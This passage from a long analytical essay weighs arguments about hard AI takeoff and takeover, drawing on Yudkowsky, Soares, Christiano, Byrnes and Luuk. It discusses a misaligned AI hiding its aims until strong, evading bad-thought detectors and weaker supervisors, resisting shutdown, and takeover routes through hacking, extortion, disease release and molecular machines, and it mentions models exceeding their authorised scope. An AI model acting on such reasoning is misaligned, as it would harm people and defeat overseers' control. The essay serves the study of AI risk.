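The half-billionth figure applies only once the system can collect energy throughout the solar system. In the first days of a takeoff, it can draw only on the Earth. Crops and pasture cover about a tenth of the planet's surface. If machines were spreading over the rest, leaving that tenth to people would mean giving up about a tenth of the sunlight within the system's reach, roughly 200 million times the share it would give up later.

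Soares recalled, without having checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. That amount is negligible over billions of years, but it could be useful to a system that needed energy quickly. Since most of that living matter is plants, people would starve long before the system needed their bodies as fuel.

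At first, however, the system would give up little by sparing people. In its first hours, with few machines, it could not use most of the Earth's sunlight or land. It might also need people to run the power stations and repair the computers. It would give up much more by sparing them once its machines had covered much of the Earth but had not yet moved into space. How long that stage lasts depends on how quickly the machines can multiply.

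Even then, the delay matters only to a system in a hurry. A secure system with goals that extend over billions of years can wait a month. A system at war with a rival may not be able to, because a lead of a few days could decide which of them gets most of the resources. Christiano considered such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A system that valued the near future much more than the distant future would also be unwilling to wait.

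Soares expects a single AI to pull ahead quickly, with little drawn-out fighting over resources. If he is right, the system would soon have no rivals, and Christiano thinks that on such views sparing people would delay it by hours or days instead of a month. Sparing people would then delay the system least in the hardest takeoffs, but those takeoffs would also leave the least time to find out whether it would choose to do so.

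### Trade and the possibility of being watched

Soares argues that offering to trade may not save people, because a sufficiently capable system could take a person apart and use the atoms to make a better trading partner, or one that needs nothing in return. He points to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around.

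A system could store scans of human brains in case it later met an alien civilisation willing to buy them. Soares finds this plausible, but the people would already have died, and what happened to the scans would depend on the aliens' compassion.

Another reply is that the system could not be sure its victory was real. Bostrom observed in 2012 that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it was in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Christiano suggested that humans who kept control of their own future could exploit this by simulating AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and rewarding the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that had really won would not know whether it was being tested. Suppose that sparing people would take a billionth of its resources, and that it saw a one-in-a-million chance of being in such a test. Sparing them would then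 be in its interest if the reward exceeded a thousandth of everything it had.

Soares replies that whoever runs the simulations has many other things to care about, such as giant gold obelisks, and limited resources for rewarding any of them. Bostrom's observation raises a further difficulty. The behaviour the system expects to be rewarded depends on who it thinks is watching and why, and a different experimenter might reward the AI that made the most paperclips.

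Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes these arguments more seriously than Soares does. He first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, and later lowered this to about 20%. But he also called it insane to depend on such reasoning, and he worried, among other things, that an AI might not consider it until too late. In a hard takeoff, the system would have to work through these arguments before it did anything irreversible.

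Soares argues only that a completely indifferent AI would kill people. He does not rule out that they would get "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or a place in an alien zoo. A takeoff that left people on such an asteroid would not be a healthy one, even though they survived.

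## Why a healthy hard takeoff might be unlikely: Yudkowsky's argument

Whether a superintelligence would spare people depends largely on the goals it has when the takeoff begins. Yudkowsky thinks its developers would almost certainly get those goals wrong. He argued for this in his 2008 chapter, then in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that he first published in 2022, and again with Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability.)

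Yudkowsky's argument has four steps. Developers must get a system's goals right before the takeoff, because nobody can correct them during it. They can test weaker systems, but those tests may not show how a stronger one will act. A system with unintended goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist correction. Few of the goals it might have would allow people to survive.

Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work. His standard for success is also low, and some outcomes that meet it would fall far short of a healthy takeoff. He would accept a powerful AI that did one huge protective task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved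 if anyone survives.

### One attempt

People usually solve hard technical problems by failing, working out what went wrong and trying again. If the failure is a hostile superintelligence, nobody is left to try again. Yudkowsky calls the first use of a system that dangerous the "first critical try", and thinks most of the danger comes from having only one. MIRI's essay describes several ways the critical try can begin, for instance when a system becomes able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. A system may have this ability before anyone tests for it, so developers might not know that the critical try has started.

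In 2008, Yudkowsky used the term "first-mover effect" for a situation in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some threshold of intelligence. He argued that building AIs that deliberately stay weak would not prevent this, because other developers would carry on. He compared their continued work to dealing cards until a superintelligence turns up, which may be the ace of hearts or the ace of clubs. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely case and advised people to prepare for one. He reasoned that a plan made for a sharp jump still works if progress turns out to be gradual, while a plan made for gradual progress fails catastrophically in a sharp jump. That advice is good only if preparing for a sharp jump does no harm in the gradual case, and a secret race to build the first aligned superintelligence could do a lot of harm.

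Developers could make corrections during the takeoff if the system let them. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and lets people switch it off. But almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself.

Christiano replied to the whole list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considered MIRI's failure weak evidence, because society has put very little effort into alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He also accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, and that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before it, which he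 denies. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study, and they have standards for understanding an AI's internal workings, which they can't yet meet. He worries more that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

Collier, who reviewed the 2025 book, argued that if progress is slow and continuous, or even relatively fast and continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal" (quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*). A hard takeoff removes most of those extra chances. If ten generations of AI follow one another within an hour, no person can use what went wrong in the third to fix the fourth. Developers would have to rely on what they learned before the takeoff, which would help only if the earlier systems resemble the later ones.

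### What tests on a weaker system can show

Developers have to train a system in safe conditions, because they can't let a dangerous one try to kill people and then correct it. The good behaviour this training produces then has to hold in dangerous conditions, where Yudkowsky expects it to fail. A more intelligent system has new options and thinks in new ways, so problems may appear that no weaker system had, and problems that developers patched may return.

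He also expects many of these problems to arrive together if an AI's abilities rise quickly, and he cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for tens of thousands of years people's desires served that end fairly well. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people developed advanced technology, including contraception, and many of them stopped having as many children as they could.

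Christiano thinks this is a weak analogy, because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. If someone had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks those humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme, he thinks it could plausibly work far beyond that range. However, the breeders in his example can inspect each generation before producing the next. In a takeoff lasting days, developers would have only hours or minutes for each inspection.

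The two also disagree about how many problems would show up early. Yudkowsky argues that if deception is typical in when it appears, about half of alignment problems will appear only after systems have begun to deceive. Christiano answers that people can study deception in advance, and that this ordering hardly affects the overall odds of success. If researchers can't solve deception, they will fail regardless of the other problems, and if they can, they will be able to observe the rest. He also sees no reason to expect a great leap from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training a system as its ability gradually rises. Unlike his argument about deception, this one depends on there being no hard takeoff.

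AIs could do the inspecting at machine speed. The usual proposal is to have a weaker, trusted AI supervise a stronger, untrusted one. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. People would need a trustworthy AI to start with. To understand what the stronger system was doing, the supervisor would have to learn the same new ideas, which might change its own goals. Spot checks may not save much work either. If the stronger system has spent six months developing a strategy for a company, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it learned.

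### Why Byrnes distrusts niceness in today's models

Byrnes accepts that today's language models generally seem nice, and he doesn't think most of them are secretly plotting. But he thinks this is weak evidence that a superintelligence would be nice, because the models' niceness comes from imitating people. Developers first train a language model to continue text that people wrote, and it picks up human habits directly, including considerate ones. They use reinforcement learning only afterwards, to strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward.

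He uses invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate that the first stage, imitation, improves a model's chances by far the most. An untrained model might have one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing the proof. Learning to imitate human text might raise that to 0.1%, then training on human preferences to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%.

The brain-like superintelligence that Byrnes expects would learn by reinforcement, without direct imitation. It could watch a man queue for ice cream and learn what he wants and how queues work, but that wouldn't make it want to queue, or want him to get his ice cream. Most people would feel at least a little for the man if he looked sad. Byrnes attributes that to innate social drives. A machine would lack these drives unless someone wrote them into its reward function (the code that scores its behaviour), and he says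 nobody knows what to write there.

His argument also applies in part to language models. He divides their behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as rudeness or incoherence. Training on human preferences removes much of the third kind, but it can't separate the first from the second because they look the same. Training for success by any available means then increases the second. He expects that if language models became superintelligent, it would be through much more of this latter training, and they would lose what now makes them mostly safe. The proportions of the three kinds are his guess, though he cites reports from heavy users that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

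### Good behaviour until strong

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system stops cooperating and acts on its real aims. A weak system with bad aims gains nothing by revealing them, since its developers would retrain it or switch it off. It does better to appear helpful until nobody can stop it.

A system planning to act against humanity can lose very little by waiting. If it thinks it would defeat humanity with 95% probability today and 99.9% in a month, and it cares about the distant future, it should wait. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that a system able to hide 95% of what it was doing would come before one able to hide everything, though perhaps by only two hours. He expected the earlier system not to try anything, because it wouldn't want to get caught. If its developers noticed it avoiding things they disapproved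 of, they would probably be pleased with how well it had learned.

Developers can try to build a detector for bad thoughts in a system instead of trusting its behavior. Yudkowsky warns that if they then train the system until the detector finds none, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that the detector misses. They can avoid this by keeping the detector out of training, but they then have to decide what to do with a system in which it finds bad thoughts.

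Christiano thinks a long, silent wait is unlikely. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training would weed out a system that held back its abilities. He expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design molecular machinery. This is a good reply to the worry about hidden abilities but a weaker one to the worry about hidden aims, because a system could do its best at every task it is given and still conceal what it would do with power.

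Some systems also can't wait for better odds. If a company replaces its model every few months, a model with bad aims has to act despite poor odds or lose its chance, and a failed attempt would warn everybody. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how people might avoid catastrophe without doing anything especially well, suggests that a merely human-level AI could find it hard to fool a supervisor, even if the checks on it are basic. So if development is gradual, there is a fair chance that some system would give itself away. In a hard takeoff, a system might have to wait only hours until it was strong enough to succeed, which would leave little time for a clumsy early attempt.

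### How many goals leave room for people

Yudkowsky thinks training is much better at producing ability than good goals. If a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But a system with the wrong goal can make perfect predictions, and if it also does well in every test its developers thought of, nothing corrects the goal. A system could have any of an enormous number of consistent goals, whereas there is roughly one accurate picture of the world for it to learn. In their 2025 book, he and Soares expect that a superintelligence built with current methods would end up with strange motivations that nobody chose.

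In 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failure, which is choosing the wrong goal for an AI, from technical failure, which is building an AI that doesn't pursue the chosen goal. The first communist revolutionaries sincerely expected to improve workers' lives, and a programmer with similar confidence in a mistaken political theory could build an AI that carried it out exactly.

A bad goal isn't likely just because there are many possible bad goals. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet most books make sense because writers don't choose letters at random, and training isn't random either. *Success without dignity* suggests that a model that has learned from a great deal of human text may already have the idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, as most people would understand it. If so, developers need only get it to act on that idea. But the model would also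 have the idea of fooling its supervisor, so the outcome depends on which idea training strengthens.

Byrnes calls himself a doomer but is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky on this point. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by building in drives such as hunger, which then shaped what each person came to want. Programmers will be able to write an AI's drives themselves, which removes one of the two steps where things can go wrong. Byrnes also thinks a wider range of goals could keep people alive than Yudkowsky believes. A superintelligence wouldn't need a perfect plan for the whole future if it wanted to gather power and hand it to a person or institution. He notes that this might lead to a permanent dictatorship, but perhaps not to extinction. And if sparing people takes as few resources as Christiano calculates, even a faint concern for them might keep them alive.

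### If the first system is aligned

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) expected almost all self-improving systems to have an incentive to keep their goals. This incentive would make a bad takeoff very hard to reverse, but it would protect good goals just as well. If the first superintelligence is aligned and has a long lead, it could also stop anyone from building a dangerous one. A hard takeoff makes such a lead more likely, so its speed could help secure a good outcome, even though it also makes mistakes irreversible.

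Early writers on friendly AI, meaning AI that is benevolent by design, hoped for something like this. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls that when he was young he assumed a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. He later wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a detailed proposal for the goals and design that a benevolent machine would need. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that because a superintelligence might become unstoppable, its designers had to give it motives friendly to people from the start. A forum post, *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, proposed a more modest "shield AI". It would value keeping the world roughly as it is, hunt down AIs that were growing too powerful too quickly, and never take more than a fixed amount of each of several thousand resources. The post suggested that even a shield without proven friendliness might be less risky than leaving careless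 people free to experiment. But if a rival without such limits had already slipped past the shield, the shield could lose because of its own limits.

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought a protective act was necessary. He expects that about two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, so the first must use its AI to stop them. To illustrate how powerful that AI would need to be, he gives the example of one that destroys every GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, though he doesn't recommend doing this. An AI that could do this could also kill everyone, so he thinks developers can't avoid the problem by building only weak systems.

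Christiano rejects the idea of a single decisive act. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, showing people convincingly what unaligned AI would do, and taking the opportunities that a hostile system would need for explosive growth. He also argues that a company able to destroy the world's chips could dictate terms to every government, and that governments would correctly treat it as a threat to their existence. Governments probably would react that way, but in a takeoff lasting a few days they might not have time. Byrnes tentatively thinks that such acts, though bad, may be less bad than the other plans.

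MIRI once hoped to build the first friendly AI, and changed course mainly because alignment came to look so difficult. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* identifies problems with that plan that better technology wouldn't remove. The project's leaders could gain the power to remake the world, and they would endanger everyone by doing something most people don't want. If they waited for the world to agree, someone else would build the machine first. An aligned system that obeyed only its owners might protect people from rival AIs but still leave most of them with no say in their future.

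### The evidence of 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems, mitigated all ten alignment failures they targeted. In September, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

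Anthropic's result favours Christiano's view because it suggests that people can identify alignment failures before the critical try, and that AIs can help reduce them before AIs are powerful enough to take over. But people can only target failures they know about, and Yudkowsky is mainly concerned about failures that nobody has seen yet. Mitigating a failure in one model also doesn't show that the fix will last in a far more intelligent one.

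OpenAI's decision gives some support to both sides. The tests exposed a fault and the company acted on it, as Christiano would hope. But OpenAI, a leading laboratory, still could not get one of its own most advanced models to stay within limits.

People learn more when a system fails a test than when it passes. If an aligned system and a misaligned system clever enough to hide its aims would each pass 95% of the time, a pass doesn't help people tell which one they have. A failure shows that something is wrong, and that the system either couldn't hide the fault or didn't try. Both passes and failures also come from systems that people could still switch off, as they could the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. None of these systems had to choose between obeying people and safely ignoring them, as a superintelligence would. The evidence therefore supports conclusions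 about that choice only to the extent that later systems resemble these.

Christiano expects that AIs able to double the speed of AI research will also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the results of a powerful AI that might be trying to fool them. Christiano answers that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is often true, but checking still takes time. If AIs produced a year's worth of alignment research overnight, people couldn't check it by morning, and in a hard takeoff they might have to rely on it by then.

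### Five conditions at 80%

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he reports that the vast majority of alignment researchers consider a sudden takeoff followed by extinction between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". *AI Ethics*, a review by the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, declines to judge much of the 2025 book's argument because so many experts disagree. One tempting way around the disagreement is to assign a probability to each step of the argument and multiply them.

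Suppose a good outcome has five conditions. The developers choose suitable goals, the training instils them, the goals survive the takeoff, the system stops any dangerous rival, and whoever directs it doesn't abuse it. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So a good outcome seems to have a 33% chance, and disaster 67%. But disaster also has conditions: the takeoff leaves no time for corrections, the tests miss the fault, the system hides its aims, those aims leave no room for people, and nothing else stops it. If each of these is given an 80% chance, the probability of disaster falls to 33%, about half the earlier figure, even though the confidence in each step is the same.

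The result depends on which outcome is the default and which has to meet the conditions. Yudkowsky treats disaster as the default, so for him one failure is enough. Many of his critics treat survival as the default. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which of them is right, because it gives the chance that all the listed conditions hold, and this equals the chance of the outcome only if there is no other way to reach it. People might survive a system with poor goals because it had no reason to kill them, or die because developers ignored a system that never hid anything. A longer list also gives a lower number. Ten conditions at 80% each give 11%, and an author can usually lengthen a list by splitting a condition in two.

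The conditions are unlikely to be independent, either. If alignment turns out to be easy, developers will probably both instil good goals and keep them intact. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, each of the five conditions for a good outcome has a 95% chance of holding, and if it is hard, each has a 35% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to 58%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 80%.

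Correlation has the opposite effect when only one of several things has to work. Christiano argues that there are many separate hopes for solving alignment, and a good outcome may need only one of them. With five independent hopes at 20% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they tend to fail together, it is much lower:

| | Independent | Partly correlated, as above | Fully correlated |
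|---|---|---|---|
| All five conditions hold, at 80% each | 33% | 58% | 80% |
| At least one of five hopes succeeds, at 20% each | 67% | 42% | 20% |

The second row also applies to routes to disaster. Soares has argued that AI could end in ruin in many separate ways, so avoiding one still leaves the others. Byrnes agrees with him that alignment is hard, but *Foom & Doom 2* points out that many of those routes depend on alignment being hard. If it isn't, they mostly disappear together. Hopes can also share a weakness, and in a hard takeoff every hope that needs another few months of research fails at once.

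With the partly correlated figures, a good outcome has a 58% chance. If the conditions for disaster were correlated to the same degree, disaster would also have a 58% chance. The two outcomes can't both happen, so their chances can't add up to 116%, and at least some of the 80% figures must be wrong. Treating the conditions as independent hides this conflict, because each outcome then has a 33% chance and the total is only 66%.

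## From thought to machines: Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario

A superintelligence with bad goals can carry them out only if it can act on the world. At the start of a hard takeoff it would be software on other people's computers, so anyone who claims it could soon reshape matter needs to explain how it would gain that ability. The best-known explanation is in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and had already appeared in his draft (Yudkowsky, 2006).

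### A week from design to machine

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the system learns to design molecules that assemble themselves into useful shapes. It orders these molecules from commercial laboratories and gets someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. The result is a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions. That machine builds a better one, which builds a still better one, until the system has what he calls "rapid infrastructure", tools that act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He imagined that this might take about a week after the system could first solve the design problem.

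Yudkowsky offered the scenario as an illustration and thought a superintelligence would probably find something better. At a million times human speed, a week would give it more than 19,000 years of thought. It could combine several weak abilities into a strong one, as a hacker combines small flaws to gain full control of a computer, and switch to another path if one was blocked. Refuting one step therefore doesn't show that every path is closed. But any path from software to new machines has to go through the physical world, and at each stage either computation or the physical world sets the pace:

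| Stage | What sets the pace |
|---|---|
| Design the molecules | Computation, if existing knowledge is good enough to predict how they will behave |
| Place and pay for the orders | Mostly computation, plus any checks the laboratories make |
| Make and ship the molecules | The physical world; about three days in Yudkowsky's telling |
| Combine them | A person's hands and working hours |
| Find out whether the result works | The physical world; nobody knows how long |
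| Correct the design and order again | Computation for the correction, then another delivery |
| Use the first machine to build a better one | The physical world, though parts this small could move very quickly |

Designing the molecules is the step closest to pure thought, and AI has become much better at some of it since Yudkowsky wrote. Since about 2020, specialised programs have predicted the shapes of many natural proteins well. No one has since built a molecular factory, which suggests that design was not the only obstacle. But these programs are not superintelligences, so this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

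The experimental delay is the time a physical test takes, however clever the person or machine that designed it. Suppose an order takes three days to arrive and another day to combine and check. If the first design works, three days of the week remain for the machines to improve themselves. One failure pushes the total past a week, and success on the fifth attempt takes 20 days. Even a successful first order would use 96 of the 100 hours that Vinge allowed for an entire hard takeoff.

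A few days' deliveries would also contain very little material. To compete with governments and armies, the system would need either large laboratories of its own, which take time to build and equip, or machines that make copies of themselves.

In his published debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that a well-designed mind would need much less data than a person but would still need some. He guessed that avoiding red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom could make science at least a thousand times faster, but only "on the cognitive part of the process"; the experiments themselves would take as long as before.

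Yudkowsky also said that his argument did not depend on the takeoff lasting a week, and that it would work equally well with two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. That may be true of software, but a project that orders materials and runs experiments gives outsiders more to notice.

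*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Over four years, that would be 25 times the normal pace. A century of progress in one week would be more than 5,000 times the normal pace. At that rate, an experiment that now takes three months would have to finish in about 25 minutes, unless the system could do without it.

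### Whether such machines are possible

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of machines that build objects with atomic precision. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that they could not work. He said the machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space they had to work in and too sticky to release what they were holding. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things from instructions. In a published debate in 2003, Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make many of the materials that engineers want.

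*grey goo is unlikely* mentions the complaint that Smalley invented an unworkable design and then argued against it. "Grey goo" is a hypothetical mass of tiny machines that consume everything around them to make copies of themselves. The essay itself considers several ways such machines might be superior to living cells and finds physical problems with them. For example, a very small machine can't melt material in one spot as a 3D printer does, because large temperature differences don't last over such short distances. A machine made largely of rare elements could not easily get enough of them outside a controlled environment.

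Cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so the possibility of such machines is not in dispute. It is still uncertain whether anyone could build something much stronger or faster than a cell, and how much work that would take. Defenders of the idea argue that molecular systems stronger than those of biology are possible. If they are right, a superintelligence could eventually build at least those systems, but it would still be unclear whether it could do so in a week.

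Supporters of the technology hope for a machine that is less independent than a swarm of microscopic robots. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a proposed device, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would make large objects with atomic precision. It would need simple raw materials, electricity and cooling, so a system that built one would still depend at first on the world's power stations and suppliers.

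Existing products with "nano" in their name are poor evidence that such a machine is close. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a chapter in the same book as Yudkowsky's, finds no significant global danger in most nanoscale technologies, but says that molecular manufacturing may pose several global risks with high probability.

More recent arguments have often concerned "diamondoid bacteria", hypothetical microscopic machines made of diamond-like material that would probably not be bacteria in any scientific sense. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) traces the phrase to a Twitter post of September 2021 and speculates that Yudkowsky invented it to make the machines seem more real. Titotal, a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, consulted Philip Moriarty, a professor who knows the experimental work, and reviewed how far the research had got, what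 obstacles it had met and how much machine learning might soon speed it up. In a later reply to a critic, titotal said that the essay examined one method of killing people and was never meant as a conclusive case against AI risk. This limit is sensible because an AI that could not build such machines might use something else.

### Takeover without nanotechnology

Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to become superintelligent very suddenly, doesn't think a takeover needs nanotechnology. In an online discussion, he assumed for the sake of argument that exotic nanotechnology doesn't exist, but still thought a superintelligence could earn or steal huge sums and break into almost every computer system within days or weeks. With copies of itself running worldwide, it could hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people into acting for it. Those people could stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence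 and, in his worst scenario, release new diseases. Some of these steps depend on physical events, but most use machines, organisations and people that already exist.

The other participant replied that superintelligence would not solve the problem of supplies. Chips need electricity, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and staff. If a superintelligence wrecked civilisation before it could replace those staff, the grid might fail within days, and the superintelligence would fail with it. He did not rule out machines that could work without long supply chains, but he expected that developing them would take at least a year of experiments.

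Byrnes answered with another thought experiment. Suppose everyone on Earth suddenly died, leaving one very capable AI with a solar panel, a chip and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, graphics chips can last decades, and houses and data centres contain millions of spare chips. The robots could collect parts, repair each other and build more robots. It might be a long time before the system could make its own chips, but it would be under no time pressure and could use slow, simple methods that no company would pay for.

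This is a good answer to the claim that such a system could not survive, but a less convincing argument that it would take the risk. A robot that can make coffee may not be able to repair another robot's motor, and a system that cares about its own survival has a strong reason to find out first. Until it has tested its replacements for human workers, it needs people to keep things running. That may protect people for a while, but they may still be unable to change the outcome, because a system could control the world's computers and extort its governments while human engineers kept the power on.

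Byrnes also mentioned Stalin, who became dictator without superhuman intelligence or new technology. The other participant pointed out that Stalin already held a powerful office and took years to remove his rivals. The example shows that a person can gain power over a state through other people, but it doesn't show that this can happen in a weekend.

### Luuk's six conditions

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a way to locate such disagreements. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, separates intelligence from two other things a system needs. Knowledge is what it can find out without running experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions it can carry out with the tools, access and permissions it has. His preprint divides a fast catastrophe into six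 conditions, some of which can go more than one way:

- **T1:** A superintelligent system exists.
- **T2:** It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a) or it doesn't (T2b).
- **T3:** If it doesn't, it gets that knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4:** It turns its knowledge into enough control for a catastrophe quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5:** With enough knowledge and control, it is able to cause the catastrophe.
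- **T6:** It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months or years. A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold and the system either has the knowledge at the start (T2a) or gets it quickly (T3a). Luuk calls this combination sufficient but not necessary, because an accident could also cause a disaster. T6 depends on the system's goals. Luuk assumes that the system will misuse its power quickly, so that he can ask whether it would get that power in time.

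He then describes three routes. In the first, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow barrier, and the system only has to get past it. In the second, everything decisive happens on computers, where the system can test its ideas very quickly. In the third, the system has to invent something physical, and slow experiments delay it.

Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario takes the third route. It depends on T3a, because nobody now knows how to build the machines, and on T4a, because the system has to get the laboratories and some willing people to cooperate. Byrnes's reply mostly combines the first two routes. Evidence that molecular machines would take years to develop is therefore a strong objection to Yudkowsky's scenario but a very weak one to Byrnes's.

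Luuk uses Archimedes to explain why intelligence can't replace knowledge. Archimedes was probably as clever as the scientists who came two thousand years later, but he didn't discover relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and observations that led to it. A superintelligence would start with far more knowledge than Archimedes had, but only what people had already learned and recorded. T2a and T2b differ on whether that knowledge is enough to build a molecular machine.

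### How far better choices can speed up discovery

Luuk models discovery as a search through a pool of ideas. A searcher tests one idea at a time, and each test takes equally long whoever runs it. A more intelligent searcher is better at choosing what to test next. Its advantage over a less able one is:

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] ÷ [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

M is the less able searcher's average wait for its next success, divided by the abler searcher's. The abler searcher picks the best available idea with probability b₁, and the less able one does so with probability b₂. Otherwise they pick at random. A fraction r of the ideas in the pool would work, so a random pick succeeds with probability r. The expression before the division sign is therefore the abler searcher's chance of success on any one test, and the expression after it is the less able searcher's.

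Suppose b₁ is 0.9, b₂ is 0.1, and one idea in a hundred would work, so r is 0.01. The abler searcher succeeds in 90.1% of its tests and the other in 10.9%, which makes M about 8.3. If a project needs 100 successes in sequence, the abler searcher needs about 111 tests and the other about 917. How long that takes depends on the experimental delay:

| Time per test | Abler searcher | Less able searcher |
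|---|---|---|
| One second | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| One hour | 4.6 days | 38 days |
| One day | Under 4 months | 2.5 years |
| One week | 2.1 years | 17.6 years |

If every idea works, r is 1 and intelligence gives no advantage. As good ideas become rarer, M rises towards b₁ ÷ b₂, which is 9 here, but never exceeds it. Luuk thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff through physical invention, because a superintelligence has little to speed up when good ideas are common, and when they are rare it has a big advantage but still has to run the experiments. Even a perfect searcher would need 100 weeks to run 100 week-long tests one after another.

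### Six simulated searches

Luuk also simulated the search. The computer models a problem with 100 possible discoveries, some of which a searcher can test only after it has made others. In five of the six scenarios, the pool also contains many ideas that can never help. He ran each scenario 100 times at each of five levels of ability, from almost random choice to a perfect searcher that always picks the best idea available. The average times to finish, in arbitrary units, were:

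| Scenario | Time per test | Ordinary (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent (b = 0.9) | Perfect (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already present, no useless ideas added | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Most knowledge already present, many useless ideas | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Digital | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital, with approvals | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
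| Physical, with approvals | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

The perfect searcher needed 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Most of this gap comes from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, since the searcher needed the equivalent of roughly nine tests in both settings. The units have no fixed length. If one unit is an hour, 902 units is more than five weeks, but if it is a second, the physical project takes 15 minutes.

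The evidence that physical invention takes months or years therefore has to come from real experiments. Luuk, who works in the drug industry, points out that a new drug can need weeks of preparation, months of safety tests and years of trials in people. But much of that time is spent protecting patients, and a system building machines for its own use might have no such reason to wait. A better comparison would be the time it takes to produce the first working version of a new material or machine, which varies enormously.

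The approvals in the simulation stand for steps such as waiting periods or a second person's permission. In the digital setting, these approvals made the superintelligent searcher about five times slower but the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower, because the superintelligent searcher had been wasting so little time on anything else. Luuk advises restricting what AI systems can access and do, not just limiting their intelligence.

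### What the bound leaves out

The factor of nine depends on b, which Luuk set at 0.1 for his ordinary searcher and which nobody has measured for human scientists. With a baseline of 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000, and the superintelligent searcher in his physical scenario was about 82 times as fast as the ordinary one. M may therefore be large only because the ordinary searcher is very poor. Whatever the baseline, 100 successive discoveries require at least 100 tests.

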